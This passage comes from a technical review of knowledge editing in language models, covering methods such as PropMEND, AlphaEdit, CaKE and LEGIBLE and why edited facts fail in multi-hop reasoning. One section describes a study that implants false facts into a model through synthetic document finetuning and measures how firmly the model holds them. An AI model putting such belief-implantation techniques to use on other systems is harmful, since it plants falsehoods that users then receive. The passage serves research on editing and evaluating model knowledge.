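| Both familiar | 8.0% | 63.1% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
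| New entities | 6.8% | 59.4% | 34.7% | 42.2% |
| New relations | 10.5% | 58.6% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Both new | 9.1% | 51.9% | 17.7% | 17.8% |

When the entities and relations are familiar, standard PropMEND and putting the facts in the prompt show no statistically significant difference. (On Llama 3.2 1B, PropMEND led by 35.3 points, but Liu and colleagues had switched to Qwen because it was much better at using facts in the prompt.) When the entities and relations are both new, PropMEND is far behind the prompt but still beats the other weight editors, none of which exceeded 11.2%.

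The larger version was trained on 30,000 examples instead of 4,000, and its auxiliary networks had 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the language model. It became nearly perfect on familiar entities and relations but did not improve when both were new. This suggests that the networks mostly learned to propagate facts through the particular entities and relations in their training data. Using facts in the prompt requires no such training, because the language model already has a general ability to use the text it is given.

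### Training on questions about each new fact

Another approach, which takes more work, is to generate questions for every edit. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) pairs each new fact with a short invented news article that explains how it came about. The model writes dozens of multi-hop questions that depend on the fact. For example, if the edit makes Robert Sterling the chief executive of McDonald's, one question could be "What is the slogan of the company that Robert Sterling leads?"

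A copy of the model, the teacher, then answers the questions with the article $c$ in its prompt. Another copy, the student, learns to give the same answers, usually without the article. For a question $q$ and response $r$, training minimises the divergence between their output distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(r \mid c, q)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(r \mid q)\big)$$

The procedure thus uses the model's skill with prompted facts to produce training data for its weights.

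Gao and colleagues compared the result with two prompting methods on Qwen3-32B. One, RippleCoT, retrieves edits and adds worked examples to the prompt. The other supplies exactly the facts each question needs. They used a filtered version of MQuAKE-CF with 341 edits, and FictBio, a set of 38 more realistic updates based on MQuAKE-T. Most of the FictBio updates give a public office or company post to a fictional person.

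| Method | FictBio | FictBio, several new facts | MQuAKE-CF | MQuAKE-CF, new question forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 94.4% | 99.0% | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| RippleCoT prompt | 93.8% | 90.6% | 83.2% | 77.2% |
| Prompt with the exact facts | 97.5% | 99.0% | 93.5% | 91.2% |

Models with edits trained into their weights can therefore match or beat a prompting method that has to find the relevant edits, but on MQuAKE-CF they still score about ten points lower than models given the right facts in the prompt. AlphaEdit, which also edits weights, scored 14.2% on the same questions, so the gap between weight-editing methods is now much larger than the gap between the best of them and prompting with the right facts.

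On another benchmark in the paper, ReCoE, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 77.9% with the new method and 54.1% with the "ICE" baseline. ICE also trains the model's weights, using text generated with the new fact in context, so the result does not show that training works better than putting the fact in the prompt.

Multi-hop scores depended heavily on the training questions. Gao and colleagues trained another student with the same articles and teacher, but only on direct questions about each edited fact. It recalled 99.4% of the MQuAKE-CF edits but scored only 60.8% on multi-hop questions. Training on multi-hop questions raised that score to 83.0%, with slightly lower recall of 97.9%.

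Some of this improvement may come from training on questions similar to those in the test. For an edit that makes Martin Luther King Jr. a citizen of Vietnam, the generated questions cover the capital, currency and official language of his country. MQuAKE includes similar questions about people's countries, so the student may have learned some of the tested consequences directly. Questions that combine several new facts are better evidence of inference, because the method generates its training questions around one new fact at a time. The student scored 99.0% on these multi-fact questions when it could reason step by step, though there were only 32 of them.

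Training also takes compute for each edit, about a quarter of a GPU-hour for Qwen3-32B on MQuAKE-CF. But the average input was 32 tokens long, compared with 775 for RippleCoT. An edit in the weights is also harder to remove than a sentence in a database.

### Using a fact and believing it

A model can reason correctly from a fact without treating it as true. When Gao and colleagues gave the teacher model a bare statement of each edit instead of a news article, it could still reason from the statement, but its output often included remarks such as "That's probably a fictional scenario". Student models trained on that reasoning recalled only 2.2% of the edits in MQuAKE-CF and answered 4.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly. With the articles, the same kind of training raised those figures to 97.9% and 83.0%.

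Students trained only on the teacher's final answers had a multi-hop score on MQuAKE-CF of 89.0% when they answered at once and 43.6% when they reasoned first. In one case, the model correctly recalled the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw, an American millionaire's son, was married to the Indian director Vishal Bhardwaj. As it kept reasoning, it concluded that this must be fictional and went back to Thaw's real wife, Evelyn Nesbit. Reasoning did not have this effect on the more plausible updates in FictBio.

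Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied this difference directly by implanting 24 false facts, at four levels of plausibility, in Llama 3.3 70B through prompting, AlphaEdit and synthetic document finetuning (SDF). They measured what they call belief depth, which covers whether the model uses the fact in distant inferences, such as rough numerical estimates several logical steps away, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged or asked to check its own answer, and whether it represents the fact internally as it represents things it learned in pretraining. They tested the last of these with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations.

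The model used prompted facts in distant inferences but abandoned them when challenged, as people reasonably do with an assumption they adopted for the sake of argument. Good multi-hop scores from a prompt are therefore weak evidence of belief. AlphaEdit failed on all three parts. SDF mostly succeeded on all three, except with falsehoods that contradict basic world knowledge. Those remained easy to dislodge, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

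The result for distant inferences may be confounded because some of the generated documents that SDF uses for training may state the consequences that the experimenters later ask about. The model could then answer correctly from memory, as it could with the questions that Gao and colleagues generated. AlphaEdit doesn't have this advantage because it uses a short statement of the fact. The tests of robustness and internal representation are less affected because they concern the implanted fact itself. For distant inferences, removing every tested consequence from the training documents would show whether the model still reaches it.

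## Why a fact written into the weights is not used in reasoning

### Two facts learned separately

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this kind of leak by inventing the facts and keeping the tested conclusions out of the training data. Each of their 693 chains links a fictional character to a spouse, and the spouse to a birthplace. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn the task. The other 243 chains, which appeared in training only as separate facts, served as the test.

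The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, and they did well on questions like "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" when they could reason step by step. When they had to answer immediately, they scored no better than chance. In the two models where this could be measured, the correct city was no more probable than a city from another chain.

The result changed when only the first fact was invented. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts linking fictional people to real things, such as a person whose favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked questions such as who created that person's favourite language. Without written reasoning, the model answered about 20% of these two-hop questions correctly, compared with about 65% when the question named the real thing. A model can therefore use a fine-tuned fact without writing out the steps, but it does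 so much less often than its knowledge of the second fact would allow.

### Where the second fact is looked up

One explanation is that the model looks up the two facts in different layers. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied hidden states (the vectors for single tokens at particular layers) into another prompt that led the model to describe whatever entity the vector encoded. When Llama 3 8B (32 layers) answered correctly, the bridge entity, such as John Lennon, first appeared at around layer 9 on average, at the end of the phrase about the performer. The answer, such as Yoko Ono, appeared at around layer 14, at the end of the prompt. When the model failed, the bridge entity appeared later, at around layer 12.

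Biran and colleagues then copied hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones, so the model had more layers left to finish its reasoning. This could correct up to 66% of the failures. That figure is an upper limit, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked.

This order matters for editors that change early layers. If a question names the subject of the edited fact, the early layers process that name and the edit takes effect. But if the edited fact comes second in the chain, its subject is the bridge entity, which the question doesn't name. The model identifies the bridge entity only after the edited layers, and the later layers may still supply the old fact.

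Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, tested GPT-J after editing it with PMET, an editor related to ROME and MEMIT. The edited model answered 64.3% of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact came first, but only 2.9% when it came second. In one example, an edit changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford, but the model still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship.

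The editing method IFMET makes each edit twice. It first edits early layers with an ordinary prompt ("The capital city of Spain is"), then deeper layers with a two-hop prompt ("The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is"). On 3,000 MQuAKE chains, this raised accuracy without chain of thought from 11.2% to 23.0%. The second edit needed both the two-hop prompts and the deeper layers. On a smaller test set, IFMET scored 28.4%, compared with 15.1% when the second edit used two-hop prompts on early layers, 17.7% when it used ordinary prompts on deeper layers, and 15.9% for PMET.

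He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tried a simpler repair called Redundant Editing, which uses ROME to write the same fact into several layers. The first two columns of results give GPT-J's accuracy on two-hop questions, and the last gives the share of neighbouring subjects in CounterFact that keep the old object:

| Layers edited | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second | Neighbours keep the old object |
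|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25.4% | 16.2% | 38.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

With six layers, the average of the two question scores rises from 16.1% to 31.6%, but the whole gain comes from questions where the edited fact is second. The answer to those questions is the new object, so a model that produced it almost regardless of the question would also do well on them. The last column suggests that this is happening to some extent. The model's text also became much more repetitive. IFMET's gain is also largest when the edited fact comes later in the chain, although it improves on PMET when the fact comes first.

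Other evidence suggests that layer order is not the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training only the first 12 or so layers on the first facts and only the next 12 on the second facts. Without written reasoning, the model still scored at about chance. They also point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by luck, so accuracy should be near 50% if order were the only problem.

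The layer order is also less regular in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that in three-hop and four-hop questions the final answer can become detectable in an earlier layer than a bridge entity. They did not find this in two-hop questions, so the layer account is better supported for those.

### Training on examples of use

Fine-tuning can change every layer, but it often fails to put a fact where reasoning needs it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on obscure biomedical and academic facts and followed the information through the layers during training. At first, the models could use the information only if the experimenters moved it to another layer. It then became usable over a wider range of layers, but in many cases this widening stopped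 before the model could use the fact unaided. Their explanation is that once a model can recite a fact, the training loss is close to zero, so there is little pressure for further change.

Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but correctly answered only 12.4% of the questions that chained two of them. Copying the hidden state of the entity named in the question to the most effective layer raised accuracy to 50.4%. The experimenters searched for that layer but added no new information, so the model must already have stored much of what it needed.

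*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tries to get the model to use an edited fact by training it on examples that require the fact. Another language model generates these examples. Suppose an edit makes someone a citizen of Japan. One example says that this person is wearing green and two other people are wearing red and blue, then asks for the citizenship of the person in green. The model has to work out who is meant before it can use the edit. Another example says that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, then asks which page mentions the person's country. Here the model has to use the edited fact first, then find the page. The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, which keeps real consequences of the edit out of the training data.

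On a revised set of MQuAKE questions, with direct answers, Llama 3 8B scored 57.1% after CaKE, 24.6% after fine-tuning on the new facts alone, and between 8.5% and 15.5% after editing with AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME. A later method, from *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), trains only the components that are active during multi-hop questions. It scored slightly higher than CaKE on GPT-J (59.3% against 56.3%).

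### Two kinds of two-hop question

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) argues that such averages hide the main failure because they mix two kinds of question. In one kind, the edited fact comes last, so the answer is the new object, which training has taught the model to produce. Fine-tuning gets 81% to 89% of these right. In the other kind, bridge questions, the answer is an older fact about the new object. For example, if an edit makes Portugal the country where gelato was created, the capital of gelato's country of origin should become Lisbon. Fine-tuning scores about 30% on bridge questions, and CaKE does no better.

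Shi tested Qwen2.5-7B on 300 two-hop cases, 241 of which end in the new object. On the full set, fine-tuning scores 71% and CaKE 75%, a much smaller gap than Yao and colleagues reported. Shi used six rewordings of each edit in fine-tuning, which may partly explain the smaller gap.

Errors on bridge questions suggest that the fine-tuned model can stop at the bridge or use the old one. After an edit that makes England the country of origin of the band The Fireballs, the model answers "England" when asked for the head of state of the band's country of origin. On a bridge question about gelato, it answers "Rome", apparently because it still uses Italy as the country of origin.

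#### Replacing the bridge

Shi tested this by patching, which means replacing a hidden state while the model processes a question. To get the model's own representation of Japan, for example, Shi gave the unedited model the sentence "This is about Japan" and recorded the hidden state at "Japan". Shi then gave an edited model a bridge question and replaced the hidden state at the end of the phrase for the bridge with the recorded one, at a layer where the model still uses that state to find the second fact.

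On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to 54–55%. The unedited model scored 51% on the original versions of the same questions. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B also recovered to roughly their normal level. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy, so the benefit came from the right entity, not from the disturbance itself. Evidently, the edited models could still carry out the second step but lacked a suitable representation of the bridge entity.

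In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, patching in the bridge between layers 2 and 10 helped an unedited model find the second fact, but patching it in late did not. The model kept using the bridge until about layer 24. At that layer, the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before editing. This rose to only 38% after fine-tuning and 37% after CaKE.

Balesni and colleagues had similarly suspected that a representation suited to producing an answer might not suit looking up another fact. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches a model to output "Hay", but a two-hop question requires the model to use Hay as the input to another lookup.

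#### Training the bridge directly

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the fine-tuning loss that pulls the bridge towards the model's own representation of the new entity. Take a description of the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of $s$" for a subject $s$, and let $b$ be the edited model's hidden state at its last token in layer $t$. The target $e$ is the unedited model's hidden state in the same layer for the new object, in a sentence like "This is about Japan". The added term is the squared distance between them, relative to the size of the target:

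$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \lVert b - e \rVert^2 \,/\, \lVert e \rVert^2$$

A second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$, penalises changes to the same kind of description for three other subjects, so that giving one person a new citizenship does not change everyone else's. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the text of the edit and $w$ is 3. The layer $t$ is the one where the model finishes using the bridge. The training data contains no multi-hop questions.

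These are the scores on 213 bridge questions from MQuAKE, without written reasoning:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original questions | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Self-distillation | 34% | 38% | 38% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The self-distillation row is based on the method of Gao and colleagues, but with about five practice questions per edit instead of dozens, so it may understate how well their method works.

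LEGIBLE lets models use new facts more often than they use their own older ones. This can happen because facts learned in pretraining can also be poorly represented at the bridge. When Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5-7B already had, accuracy on questions with untrained second relations rose from 75% to 89%. The scoring is also lenient, counting an answer as correct if the right name appears anywhere in a short output. Under a stricter rule, LEGIBLE scored 50% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 35% for the unedited model and 14% for CaKE.

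The improvement carried over to other tests. On the RippleEdits questions where the edited fact is the first hop, LEGIBLE scored between 49% and 63% on the three models, while CaKE scored between 29% and 31%. On the partly invented chains from Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B scored 17% with fine-tuning and 49% with LEGIBLE, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity. LEGIBLE did less well on the fictional people and companies used to test PropMEND, where Qwen2.5-7B reached at most 34%.

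The best evidence for Shi's explanation comes from changing only the loss's target. When the loss pulled the bridge towards the vector that makes a model output the new object's name, accuracy was only 22% or 23%. Pulling it towards the representation of an unrelated entity gave between 15% and 23%, so extra training at the right place is not enough.

LEGIBLE lowers accuracy on other subjects of the same relation. With it, Qwen2.5-7B kept 66% of its correct answers about those subjects, and Llama 3 8B kept 46%. With fine-tuning, they kept 42% and 26%, and with AlphaEdit, 98% and 99%.

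#### Why AlphaEdit fails on the other questions

AlphaEdit has the opposite pattern to fine-tuning. It scores between 46% and 53% on bridge questions, close to the unedited models, but between 2% and 12% when the edited fact comes second and the question therefore never names its subject.

The layer account explains the low scores well. AlphaEdit changes early layers, and the change takes effect when the subject's name appears. If the name is in the question, the new object can reach later layers much as an ordinary stored fact would. If the subject is itself a bridge, its name is not in the question and the edit does not take effect. Fine-tuning more readily produces the new object at the end of a chain, but it leaves the bridge mostly unchanged. The two methods therefore fail for different reasons, which a single average score for multi-hop questions cannot distinguish.

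### Explanations based on pretraining

Other recent studies focus more on what a model learned before the edit. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models recalled about 97% of single facts but answered only 1% or 2% of two-hop questions. Adding text that combined facts about some of the people raised the score on new questions about those people to as much as 78%. For people whose facts had appeared only separately, the score stayed at 2% or less. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must encounter combined facts in pretraining, although they suspect that their models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

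Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar limit in an eight-layer model trained on artificial symbols. The model could answer a new two-hop question if it had been trained to use the second fact as a second hop in other questions, but not if it had learned that fact only in isolation. It began to succeed on new questions as its representations of each entity became consistent across contexts. When it failed, it still represented the bridge (the entity linking the two facts) well, and the problem was in the upper layers. On single-fact questions, the lower layers find the answer, so the upper layers learn only to output it. Running the data through the same layers twice largely solved the problem.

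These results conflict with Shi's less than they seem to. The bridges in Shi's experiments are real countries, people and institutions, and facts about them probably appeared in many contexts during pretraining. LEGIBLE makes a new fact lead to one of these familiar entities, then relies on the model's existing ability to continue from there. Shi did not test chains in which both facts are invented, where pretraining provides no such ability. A new first fact may therefore go unused because the bridge is poorly represented, and a new second fact because the model lacks practice with it.

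Successfully writing a fact into the weights does not fix a model's general weakness at combining facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested newly pretrained models on a two-hop question with all the facts in the prompt, which gave three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy. The best models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

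Shi's main experiments use models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models, and nearly all the tests chain two facts. Doubling Qwen2.5 from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised fine-tuning's score on bridge questions only from 30% to 38%, while LEGIBLE reached 78%. Yao and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning worked much better on a larger model, scoring 50.2% on MQuAKE at 70 billion parameters compared with 24.6% at 8 billion, but their score combines the two kinds of question.

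All these tests also require the model to answer without writing out its reasoning. If a model writes the bridge's name first, it can process that name from the first layer, as it would in a question about a single fact. Models could use Balesni and colleagues' invented facts this way, but the same models scored at chance when they had to answer immediately.
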